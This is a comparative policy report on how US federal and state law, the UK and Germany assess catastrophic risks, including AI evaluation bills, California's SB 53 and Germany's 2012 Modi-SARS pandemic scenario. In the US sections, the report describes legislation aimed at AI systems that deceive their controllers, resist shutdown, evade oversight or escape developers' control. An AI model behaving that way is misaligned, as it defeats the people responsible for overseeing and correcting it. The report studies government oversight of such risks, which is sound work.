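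The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme. The programme would mainly collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", using classified tests that include attacks by experts as skilled as real adversaries. It would give each participant a formal report on its results and, where feasible, arrange independent third-party assessments. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

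Much of the plan would be an assessment. The Secretary would have to summarise the test results, evaluate whether the systems could escape human oversight or pose existential risks, and set out options for dealing with any imminent danger. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise. These duties go well beyond those in the 2022 Act, which requires no recommendations on prevention.

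The bill defines an adverse incident too broadly. The definition includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which covers any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, departs from its operators' rules or operates beyond the scope they intended. Only the last category, other unpredictable behaviour, requires harm to humanity. Read literally, the definition would cover a model that wrote 300 words when a user had asked for 200. The probability of at least one such incident is close to 100 percent for every model, so an estimate that followed the statutory definition would not help Congress distinguish dangerous systems from those that make minor errors. The department could fix this by reporting serious incidents separately, but the sponsors would do better to add a severity threshold.

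The computing threshold is precise and much harder to change. The Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This requirement protects companies from sudden expansion of the programme. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Secretary could not add them to the programme without Congress's approval.

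A later draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office may include parts of the proposal. The draft is mostly about other aspects of technology, such as children's safety online, but it contains a title on AI risk. Two section headings in that title, "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", match those in S. 2938.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

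The House passed its defense bill for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department of Defense. This duty would be useful for assessing risk, but it would cover only past failures and only one department.

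Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that the Secretary of Defense review "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the department's use of advanced AI. The review would cover systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight. The department would have 180 days to report to Congress and another 30 to publish an unclassified summary. The amendment's definition of catastrophic risk includes mass casualties and an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

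Foushee's amendment would also have required the department to create a process for deciding whether a system posed an unacceptable risk to human control, and would have barred it from spending money on a system that failed. The drafting was very broad. The amendment covered models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in S. 2938, and would have barred spending on any advanced system that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" deceive the people controlling it. Taken literally, this ban might have stopped the department from buying most leading models.

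Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an amendment to the same committee print that would create a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the department's chief AI officer, with annual reports to the armed services committees (Harrigan, 2026). Unlike section 1535, the amendment defined AGI, describing it as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. Staff would run war games about AI crises, write plans for responding to them and study whether the department should build AGI itself in a secure facility. With Honor Action (2026), an advocacy group, had asked senators in March to give the chief AI officer similar responsibilities.

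Both amendments were submitted to the House Rules Committee, which allowed the full House to vote only on amendments printed in its report. MeriTalk's account of the technology provisions in the bill that passed mentions neither. The amendments show what two members wanted, but shouldn't be counted as duties.

Even the incident programme is not yet law. The Senate committee reported its own bill in June, but on 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on it. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said the defense authorization still faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future", with Democrats preparing to take over both chambers. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before the next one convenes in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

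### California's duty to analyse threats to infrastructure

California's SB 896 requires officials to analyse AI threats themselves. The bill, by State Senator Bill Dodd, passed both chambers unanimously. The governor signed it on 29 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to a list of new laws from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, 2024).

The Act requires two state agencies to assess generative AI, which produces text, images and code. The Department of Technology must update a report to the governor on the risks and uses of generative AI. The Office of Emergency Services must analyse the threats it could pose to the state's critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass-casualty events.

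Both tasks began as executive policy. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom explained that the law required the two bodies to update reports his September 2023 order had called for. The Act made the tasks statutory duties, which a later governor can't simply drop.

The duty is weak in practice because its wording is vague. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*, the Office of Emergency Services must perform the analysis "as appropriate". An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*, called for it "as often as is deemed appropriate" by the office's director, which clearly gave the director discretion over frequency. The final wording could refer to how often the office does the analysis, how thorough it is or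 whether it is needed at all. If the office went two years without an analysis, it could argue that none had been appropriate, and a court would have no missed deadline to cite, unlike the judge in the lawsuit over the climate assessment.

It is unclear whether the office has published an analysis under SB 896. Some of the work started before the Act. In a statement quoted by the Californian television station KEYT, Newsom wrote that the office had been working with frontier model companies under his order. There are good reasons not to publish a detailed study of how to attack a power grid, but a short public account of the sectors studied and the main conclusions would carry much less risk and would let legislators check that the work has been done.

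The subject is also narrower than global catastrophic risk. It would cover an attack that shut down water treatment across California or a grid failure that spread to other states. A pandemic caused by a virus designed with AI would not clearly qualify, because the virus would harm people directly, even though it would soon overwhelm hospitals.

### SB 53 and the 50-death threshold

A year later, California placed duties on AI companies. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) applies its main duties to large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to safety and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Internal use matters because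 a company may rely on a model for its own research, and give it wide access to its computers, long before anyone outside can examine it.

Officials have lighter duties. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents that developers and the public report to it. Johnson (2025), writing for the news site CalMatters, expects this to give a clearer idea of how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction. But the office must anonymise the report, so readers won't learn which models were involved. Because very few companies are large enough to be covered, the office may have to leave out a good deal of detail to stop readers from guessing.

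Two other annual duties begin at the same time. The Attorney General must report on what employees of AI companies have disclosed under the Act's whistleblower protections, and the Department of Technology must recommend changes to outdated definitions. The second duty sensibly addresses the problem of fixed computing thresholds, although the legislature still has to act on the advice.

No official has to combine the companies' risk summaries into an assessment for the state. The annual report covers incidents, which are narrowly defined. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model escaped its controls without deceiving or hurting anyone, the report might never mention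 it, even though officials could learn a great deal about future danger from the escape.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

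A catastrophe under SB 53 can be far smaller than harm to civilization. RAND discussed a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which is 200,000 times SB 53's threshold for deaths and 10,000 times its threshold for damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of equipment would qualify under SB 53 but would hardly show in the world's economic statistics.

A low threshold suits a law that regulates companies. A developer can plan for a bad incident and investigate it afterwards, and a model that could help someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon deserves attention whether or not it threatens humanity. The threshold is much less helpful for estimating the chance of something far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that deaths in AI incidents follow a power law, so that the chance of an incident killing more than *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). The share of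 incidents with more than 50 deaths that also exceed 10 million is then

(10,000,000 / 50)^(−α) = 200,000^(−α).

The share is 1 in 200,000 if α is 1, and about 1 in 450 if α is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value, or whether the worst AI disasters would follow the same pattern as smaller ones. A state would need a long record of disasters to find out.

The single-incident requirement also excludes the slower harms RAND described, such as weakened institutions, which could build up through many small effects from many companies' products.

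New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish information about their safety measures and report serious incidents to the state. Hochul announced that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue annual reports. A financial regulator has long experience of examining powerful companies, which may be more useful here than expertise in disasters. But the office will assess companies individually rather than the overall risk from AI.

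### Whether officials need the companies' information

Hawley and Blumenthal want federal decisions about AI to rest on tests that require the developers' cooperation. Officials do need that cooperation for one part of assessing AI risk, but they can properly assess the rest from outside the companies.

Take the risk that AI helps to bring down a power grid. In simplified form, the expected damage is

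chance that a model can plan the attack × chance that someone uses it, or that it acts alone × chance that the grid's defences fail × damage if they do.

The first factor depends heavily on what the newest models can do. Officials can test a model once it is on sale, but by then its developer may already be using a better one internally. The second factor depends partly on the model's safeguards and partly on who wants to attack the grid. Utilities and emergency planners know far more than any AI company about the last two factors. California could therefore do much of its infrastructure analysis without seeing developers' code, and that analysis would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

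The Pentagon's committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, yet section 1535 gives it no right to see what American companies have in development. It must also forecast what China and other adversaries will do, and no American disclosure law will give it their companies' internal records. For that forecast it needs reports from intelligence agencies, which the under secretary on the committee can obtain.

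Officials can sometimes get information without compelling companies to provide it. California's emergency office worked with frontier developers before SB 53 existed, and the Department of Defense can require access in its contracts. But cooperation depends on good relations. Basumallik and colleagues mention a "blow-up" between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a leading AI company, over contract terms in February 2026. A legal duty to disclose would still apply after such a dispute. It would also apply to the company least willing to cooperate, whose model may be the one officials most need to examine.

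The form of officials' access matters as much as their right to it. Under SB 53, officials see a company's summary of its own assessment. They can learn what the developer believes, but can't easily find out whether its tests were any good. S. 2938 would let officials repeat the tests on the model itself, which is a much better check if the Department of Energy has people who can do it. Harrigan's amendment addressed staffing by requiring at least half of the technical staff on AGI to have graduate-level education or equivalent experience, and by offering placements of at least 90 days at AI companies. S. 2938 has no such requirement and authorises no money.

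Handing over weights also creates a security risk, because a thief could steal the copy in the government laboratory, remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer's knowledge. S. 2938 makes the testing classified but sets no specific rules for protecting the weights. Inspectors could avoid much of the risk by running their tests on the developer's own computers. The bill would allow this, because it lets officials request materials but doesn't require them to. A clause preferring on-site inspection would be safer than leaving the choice to officials.

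California has come closest to combining the two kinds of knowledge, perhaps by accident, because its Office of Emergency Services both receives developers' confidential summaries under SB 53 and analyses threats to infrastructure under SB 896. The office could use the summaries to decide which attacks to study in its threat analyses, but neither law requires it to.

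## The United Kingdom: a legal duty on local bodies and a policy for central government

Britain's main statute on emergencies requires local bodies, including police forces, councils and health services, to assess the risk of emergencies. Ministers assess risks to the whole country only because successive governments have chosen to. In the United States, Congress and the states have placed their duties to assess catastrophic risk mainly on government departments and, for AI, on developers.

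### The duty on local responders

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 became law on 18 November 2004. Castle Point Borough Council's guide, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, traces the law to the fuel protests and floods of 2000 and the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001. After these emergencies, the government reviewed and replaced the Civil Defence Act 1948.

The 2004 Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment "in a place in the United Kingdom", or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The Cabinet Office's consultation paper *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) reprints the Act's list of eight kinds of harm that count as damage to human welfare, including death, homelessness and disruption to supplies of food, water, energy or money.

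This definition does not limit how large an emergency can be or where it begins. A nuclear war between two distant countries or a supereruption in Indonesia would qualify if it threatened Britain's food supply. But the list of eight harms is closed, so foreign interference in an election would probably not qualify unless it also caused one of them.

Section 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires Category 1 responders, such as the emergency services and local authorities, to assess the risk of an emergency "from time to time". They must also assess the risk of an emergency that would require them to use their own functions, and maintain plans for dealing with one. Category 2 responders, such as utilities and transport operators, only have to cooperate and share information.

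The Act therefore connects assessment to planning more closely than the American law of 2022 does, but it is weaker on timing because it requires assessment only "from time to time". A council that last assessed its risks in 2019 could argue that a gap of seven years meets that requirement, whereas the plaintiffs in the American climate case could point to a missed deadline.

Local responders work together in Local Resilience Forums, which follow police boundaries and publish community risk registers. A forum isn't a legal entity and can't give its members orders. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that participation and funding vary from place to place, and has asked whether giving forums a legal basis would help.

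The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* cites the section 2 duty and refers readers to the national register for the emergencies the country could face "over the next two years". That description is out of date, since the national register now uses a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards.

This arrangement suits floods, because a council knows which streets lie near the river, but it works badly for global catastrophes. Although a borough has the legal duty to assess risks, it cannot estimate the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It has to rely on central government for that estimate and can add only an account of the local consequences.

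Every five years, central government must review the 2005 regulations made under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, but this duty does not extend to assessing hazards. The Act also lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations without Parliament's prior approval, a power no government has used, even during COVID-19. The Act's sections on monitoring and enforcement are in the part on local arrangements.

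### How central government assesses national risks

The Cabinet Office describes the national arrangements as "non-statutory". Their main product is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified study of the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. The National Risk Register is the public version. The government first published it in 2008 and released the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

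The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, explains that officials first consult experts inside and outside government about which risks to include. A lead department for each risk then assesses its likelihood and impact, and panels of outside specialists review these assessments.

The department writes one reasonable worst-case scenario instead of assessing every form the hazard could take. The scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible", according to a Cabinet Office account of the method published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes it as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

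The department then gives the scenario two scores:

- Likelihood runs from 1 to 5, in bands of less than 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent and more than 25 percent. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts, because attackers change their methods quickly.
- Impact also runs from 1 to 5. It takes in seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and international order, and the most severe of these drive the score.

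The 2026 register lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reports that seven of the risks are new, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats. A future pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which puts it among the most serious entries.

The short horizon makes some dangers look more remote than they would over a lifetime. A pandemic has a probability *p* of between 5 and 25 percent over five years. If that rate stays the same and each five-year period is independent, the chance of at least one in 30 years, the period used in the American law, is

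1 − (1 − *p*)⁶,

or between about 26 and 82 percent.

At the low end of the scale, hazards with very different probabilities get the same score. RAND's annual figures imply a five-year probability of about 0.03 percent for a supereruption and 0.00005 percent for a 3,000-metre asteroid impact. Both would score 1, although the supereruption is almost 700 times as likely.

The impact scale has the same problem at the top. The British register uses "catastrophic" for its highest band of national harm, which now includes the loss of drinking water over a wide area. An event that killed half of humanity could not score higher. This matters little to a planner choosing which emergencies to rehearse this decade, but someone comparing global catastrophic risks would need more steps at both ends.

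The method may also screen out some of these risks before scoring begins. The account published by the Inquiry lists insufficient evidence as a possible problem in assessing a proposed risk. If officials leave risks out for that reason, they will tend to omit hazards that have never happened.

The government can still study a worldwide danger when no statute requires it to. For example, it recently published an assessment of how global biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse could affect British security, and then commissioned three years of research on early warning.

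### Artificial intelligence as a chronic risk

The 2023 register included advances in AI. According to BBC News' *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, the dangers it described were harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. The government has since decided to treat AI as a chronic risk, a continuous problem that does damage over many years. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response.

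The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published on 8 July 2025, covers 26 of these slower problems. It gives none of them a score for likelihood or impact, because the government considered such estimates less effective for lasting, interconnected problems. The government used workshops and scenarios to explore possible futures.

The AI entry focuses on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud and lost jobs, and a diagram includes the possibility that such models might help someone design a biological weapon. The entry lists an arms race between countries among the longer-term uncertainties, but it doesn't discuss humans losing control of an AI system.

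In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. None of the seven risks added in July was an AI loss-of-control scenario. The guide to the new edition discusses AI mainly as a means of making cyberattacks faster and easier.

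The division between acute and chronic risks works reasonably well for an ageing population but less well for AI, which could both erode employment over 20 years and cause a disaster within hours. The government has partly allowed for this by requiring departments to show how chronic risks affect the acute ones they own. An official assessing a cyberattack should therefore consider what AI adds. But no department has to write a worst case for an acute AI emergency that has no entry of its own.

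Climate tipping points fall into a similar gap. Asked how he had considered them for the 2025 register, Jarvis (2025) answered in *Climate Change* that the register focuses on discrete events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". He can't have meant "likely" literally, since the register includes events with a probability below 0.2 percent. The register leaves out gradual changes because they aren't discrete events, even when they could end in an abrupt change.

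Other parts of government do look further ahead. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes several possible futures for AI to policymakers, though it carries a notice that it isn't a statement of policy. Ministers have promised a new chronic risks analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029, and the current AI entry will be badly out of date by then.

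### Pandemic planning before 2020

The British system had ranked a pandemic among the country's gravest risks for years before COVID-19. It failed mainly in its choice of scenario, not in its estimate of probability. The Cabinet Office now acknowledges that the reasonable worst case "had been based on influenza".

Planners use a scenario to decide what to buy and practise. Influenza spreads quickly, so planners who expect it tend to assume that they can't stop it and concentrate on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. Under that assumption, it makes sense to buy antiviral drugs for influenza, which are of no use against a coronavirus. Mass testing and contact tracing might slow a coronavirus, but they seem less urgent to someone planning for influenza.

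The Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The assessment had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario, and the resulting plans focused more on dealing with a disease's effects than on preventing its spread. The Inquiry also criticised officials for neglecting how risks combine and how emergencies affect vulnerable people.

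Its third recommendation was a new approach to risk assessment that would consider a wider range of scenarios, including how to prevent an emergency and how several risks might interact. This was good advice because two diseases can be equally probable and kill the same number of people but require quite different preparations, a difference that is missed when only a single worst case is assessed.

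The UK Government (2025) replied that it had already reformed the assessment extensively but needed to go further. It set up expert groups to challenge departments' assumptions and published the analysis of chronic risks. It also began a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that starts from the country's capabilities and tests them against a broader set of scenarios. That could be the most useful change, because officials can find out that hospitals have too few staff without having to predict the right disaster.

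In response to the central criticism, the government committed only to reviewing, from late 2025, how to refer to variations and additional scenarios "more prominently". The review was still under way in July 2026, and the changes will begin in 2027, about three years after the Inquiry reported.

The pandemic entry has since improved. It now concerns an unknown pathogen, sometimes called "disease X", and the planning covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The guide acknowledges that the true share could be higher or lower depending on the pathogen, but the register still gives planners a single worst case to work from.

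The government also tested its plans in autumn 2025 through Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The early findings contributed to a new strategy published in March 2026.

### Proposals for an independent body

The Inquiry's tenth recommendation was to create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness for emergencies that affect the whole of society and to examine the government's plans. A body created by statute could criticise a department without depending on that department for its existence.

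In a December 2021 report on preparing for extreme risks, a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a government chief risk officer, and much more openness about the classified assessment. The Cabinet Office says the inquiry informed the changes of method behind the 2023 register, and that edition released some previously secret information. But ministers didn't create the new office. Responsibility stayed in the Cabinet Office, where a single directorate has handled both long-term resilience and crisis response since 2025.

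The government gave the Covid-19 Inquiry a similar answer. It agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny to avoid groupthink, but considered a new statutory body unnecessary because the National Audit Office, a parliamentary committee and the expert groups already examine its work. It offered to add panels, each chaired by someone from outside government, to examine preparedness for one major risk at a time. The government would publish the panels' recommendations and what it had done about them, except for anything that had to stay secret.

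These panels could do much of what the Inquiry wanted. A specialist panel on pandemics may know more about its subject than a permanent body responsible for all risks. But the Cabinet Office arranges the panels and can stop arranging them. The panels also concentrate on whether the plans are adequate, so a panel that accepts the official scenario could approve plans that suit it even if it is the wrong scenario to prepare for.

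The timetable has already slipped. In July 2025 the government expected the panels to start work in April 2026, but its July 2026 report describes a pilot held in December 2025 and refers to the launch of the full programme as still to come. The government had also promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish what it expects of lead departments, and it now plans to do so in autumn 2026. Neither delay broke the law. Such delays are common in government and neither is disastrous, but they show how little holds ministers to a promise about preparedness.

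### Why ministers have not bound themselves

The government's main argument is that responsibility should rest with the departments that have the expertise. The energy department, for example, knows the companies that would restart the power grid, and moving its work to the centre could leave people unsure who was in charge. This is a good reason to keep lead departments but a weak argument against a legal duty, because Parliament could place the duty on those same departments.

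The Cabinet Office also relies on ministers' accountability to Parliament. A secretary of state has to answer for the department's performance, and since 2025 the government has described its annual statement on risk and resilience as a continuing commitment. But Parliament as a whole sees only the public register, and a minister can answer a direct question without revealing whether officials have assessed the risk, as Jarvis did when asked about loss of control.

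The present system's record is a stronger argument for it. The government published new editions of the register in 2023, January 2025 and July 2026, and officials now revise entries in the classified assessment continuously. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to follow this process. The register has also continued through several changes of government since 2008. A badly drafted legal duty can produce less than a policy that officials believe in. The American law, for example, has so far produced one contractor's study.

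A government that abandoned the register would attract criticism, but it could weaken the policy with little public attention by shortening the horizon, merging awkward risks or delaying an edition. These are the choices that matter most for unlikely disasters, which few constituents complain about.

In 2026 the government reopened the question as part of its review of the 2004 Act. It consulted from 14 July to 4 October, asking whether national arrangements should come under the Act and what effects their non-statutory status had had. Respondents had 250 words to answer the second question. The Cabinet Office promised a response by 27 December, 12 weeks after the closing date, and the review's report is due in March 2027.

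Ministers did not propose to bind themselves in that paper. They described the existing law as robust and wanted clear evidence of costs and benefits before changing it. Amending the 2004 Act would need a new Act of Parliament, so a government bill on this point would ordinarily follow the review. A backbencher or peer can propose a duty sooner, as Lord Bird did with his Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

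Adding ministers to the list of bodies in section 2 would change little, because they already assess emergencies much more often than "from time to time" requires. A duty would be worth having if it required the government to do what the present method leaves out: assess extremes that officials consider too unlikely for a reasonable worst case, look decades ahead, and explain publicly whenever it decides that a risk has too little evidence to assess.

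## Germany: an annual risk analysis for parliament

Since 2009, Germany has had the sort of national duty that British ministers have avoided. Section 18 of its Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance Act (ZSKG) requires the federal government to prepare a nationwide risk analysis with the states. Since 2010, the interior ministry has had to report the results each year to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The 2012 analysis covered a pandemic caused by a fictional coronavirus, seven years before COVID-19 appeared.

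### How the duty arose

Under the German constitution, the federal government protects the population in war and the states deal with all other disasters. In December 2002 the two levels agreed that this strict division would not work in an emergency of national importance, and that they would share responsibility for very large disasters. The federal government's third report under section 18, *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013), describes the agreement as a practical political understanding that gave nobody new legal powers. Joint risk analysis was one way to put the agreement into effect.

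The bill that became the 2009 law required only the analysis. Legislators amended it to add the annual report and a duty to pass on the danger reports of an expert commission on civil protection. Without the amendment, ministries could have met their obligation without showing parliament anything.

German statutes usually state duties in the present tense. The federal government "prepares" the analysis and the ministry "informs" the Bundestag, and these verbs are as binding as "shall" in an American law. It is less clear which risks the analysis must cover. Section 18 calls for a risk analysis "for civil defence" (*für den Zivilschutz*), which in German law means protecting civilians in war. A narrow reading would exclude floods and natural epidemics. The government relied on the 2002 understanding to include them, so a later government could return to the narrow reading without asking parliament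 to change the law.

### From a hazard to a score

A steering committee of federal ministries, which the interior ministry coordinates, sets the rules and chooses the hazards. A working group of specialist agencies does the analysis under the Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance (BBK). The process has five steps:

1. The steering committee selects a hazard in general terms, such as an extraordinary epidemic.
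2. The agencies propose a specific event. Once the committee approves it, they write a scenario covering the cause, the course, the warning time, the official response and the effects on essential services.
3. They assign the event to one of five likelihood classes.
4. They score the damage from A to E on 16 measures, which cover people, the environment, the economy and less tangible things such as public order and cultural property.
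5. The steering committee considers what action the results call for and agrees the report to the Bundestag.

The agency that knows most about the hazard leads the work. This resembles the British system of lead departments, except that the German government publishes the whole scenario and its assumptions instead of a short summary.

The likelihood classes run from E, for events expected at least once in ten years, to A, for those expected less than once in 10,000 years. This scale distinguishes rare events better than the British one, but a supereruption and the impact of a 3,000-metre asteroid would still both fall in the lowest class.

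Like the British scale, the German damage scale can't distinguish a catastrophe from a much smaller disaster, because its top class covers every event with more than 10,000 deaths.

Like their British counterparts, the agencies write a reasonable worst-case scenario. But the Bundesregierung explains that where evidence was lacking, they assumed the more favourable course so that nobody could accuse them of exaggerating. They assumed, for instance, that the pandemic would not leave several vital services without enough staff to operate. The scenario is therefore milder than the worst plausible case, and a planner who treats it as that case would underestimate how bad things could get.

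### The 2012 pandemic analysis

The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, led the analysis of "Modi-SARS", a fictional virus almost identical to the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. The main difference is that people infected with Modi-SARS become contagious as soon as symptoms appear, which makes it much harder to isolate them in time. The analysts chose a SARS-like virus partly because the real SARS virus had quickly pushed very different health systems to their limits.

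In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people at markets in Southeast Asia. Ten infected travellers bring it to Germany. Two of them meet unusually large numbers of people, one while working at a trade fair in the north and the other after returning to university in the south from a term in China. The authorities start closing schools, cancelling large events and quarantining contacts after ten patients have died.

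The model rests on a few strong assumptions:

- Nobody is immune at the start, and nearly everyone who catches the virus falls ill.
- About 10 percent of the sick die. The real SARS virus was much deadlier for old people than for children, but the model treats all ages alike.
- Each infected person infects three others on average, or 1.6 while countermeasures are working, from day 48 to day 408.
- Survivors are immune for 360 days and can then catch a mutated form.
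- No drug works against the virus, and a vaccine takes three years.

Reducing the number of people each case infects from 3 to 1.6 greatly slows the epidemic, because infections multiply at each round of transmission. If nothing else slowed the spread, one case would lead to about 59,000 (3¹⁰) new cases in the tenth round without countermeasures, and about 110 (1.6¹⁰) with them. The epidemic still grows, but the first wave peaks after about 300 days instead of 170, which gives hospitals and manufacturers more time to prepare.

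| Wave | Days | Total falling ill | Ill at the peak | Ill at the peak without countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–411 | 29 million | 6 million | 19 million |
| Second | 412–692 | 23 million | 3 million | 6.5 million |
| Third | 693–1,052 | 26 million | 2.3 million | 3.3 million |

The waves cause a total of 78 million illnesses in a population of 80 million, although some people fall ill more than once. The analysts expected at least 7.5 million deaths, about 9 percent of the population. This figure covers only deaths directly from the infection. Other patients would die because hospitals and care services could not look after them.

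Medical care collapses nationwide during the first wave, when more than 4 million people need a hospital bed and Germany has only 500,000, many already occupied. Medicines, protective equipment and disinfectant run short. Doctors have to decide whom to treat, and the analysts warned that no guidelines existed for doing this in a pandemic and that the ethical questions should ideally be settled beforehand. Power and water supplies continue, but only because the scenario assumes enough specialists stay healthy to run them.

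The analysts placed the pandemic in likelihood class C, for events expected once in 100 to 1,000 years. If each year is independent, the chance over 30 years is about 3 to 26 percent. The British register's estimate is higher, but it is for a different event. The virus in the German scenario, Modi-SARS, is unusually deadly, and a milder pandemic would be more likely. There is no long record of comparable pandemics, so the German classification must depend largely on judgement.

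Modi-SARS would meet the threshold of 10 million deaths that RAND discussed for a global catastrophe. The virus spreads across Asia, Europe and North America, and deaths in Germany alone would reach three quarters of that number. But the report does not estimate deaths abroad, and it treats the rest of the world mainly as the source of the virus and of imports that might stop.

### Whether politicians ignored it

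After COVID-19 reached Germany, the television programme *Frontal 21* said the 2012 analysis read like a blueprint of the crisis. Members of the Left party quoted this when they asked the government in 2020 what it had done with the report. In its July reply, the government objected that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the new virus. COVID-19 was indeed less severe, killing a far smaller share of those infected, and vaccines arrived within about a year. But many of the practical problems were the same, including shortages of protective equipment and the need to keep intensive care from being overloaded.

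The report received some official attention, so the claim that everyone ignored it is too strong. The government published it in January 2013. While the work was under way, officials had given the scenario to the states' disaster authorities and informed the states' senior health officials through their working group on infection control. The Bundestag's interior committee had the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and dealt with it on 17 June, about three months before a federal election. Several federal ministries later contributed to the national pandemic plan of 2017.

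None of this shows that the analysis changed Germany's preparations. When members asked what lessons it had drawn, the government mentioned the 2017 plan but did not identify anything in the plan that came from the Modi-SARS work. Asked about the warning that doctors would have to choose between patients, it described the intensive-care capacity Germany had added during the pandemic but gave no example of earlier preparation for such choices.

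The missing step was a political evaluation. The 2012 report distinguishes risk analysis, which describes what could happen, from risk evaluation, in which politicians decide how much protection people should have, what risk is acceptable and what to spend. It says that evaluation must follow analysis, but Section 18 requires only the analysis and the report, so neither parliament nor any ministry broke the law by omitting the evaluation.

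In 2020 the government said that disaster protection and pandemic preparation were the states' responsibility, that it had no power to supervise them, and that it knew of no evaluation by any state. The states may have acted anyway, but the answer suggests that nobody in the federal government had asked them. The government was right about the constitution, but this is a weaker defence than it seems, because the 2012 report assigned the federal steering committee, which included the health ministry throughout, to assess what action was needed in response to the results.

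With BBK funding, Nagels, Winter and colleagues at the Free University of Berlin studied how the Bundestag had received the reports. They interviewed 15 current and former members of parliament and held two group discussions with members' research staff. In *Von fachlicher Risikoanalyse zu politischer Risikobewertung* (2021), they conclude that the analyses received only limited attention in committees and plenary sessions before COVID-19 and did not have the intended effect on federal politics. Members had little time and many competing subjects, and some were unsure which level of government was responsible for civil protection.

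It is therefore fairer to say that the analysis was read but not acted on than that it was ignored. British planners prepared for influenza, while German analysts picked a virus much closer to the one that came. The better scenario helped Germany very little when nobody had to decide what to do about it.

### Later scenarios and gaps in reporting

Some of the annual reports contain no new analysis. The first, from the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2010), explained the method, and the second described the preparations. The third contained the pandemic scenario and one about extreme floods from melting snow. *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2013* (Bundesregierung, 2013) dealt with a winter storm and a storm surge, and *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2016* (Bundesregierung, 2016) dealt with a release of chemicals. According to Nagels and colleagues,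 the government had presented eight analyses by December 2021. Analyses since 2015 have included recommendations, which the Modi-SARS analysis lacked.

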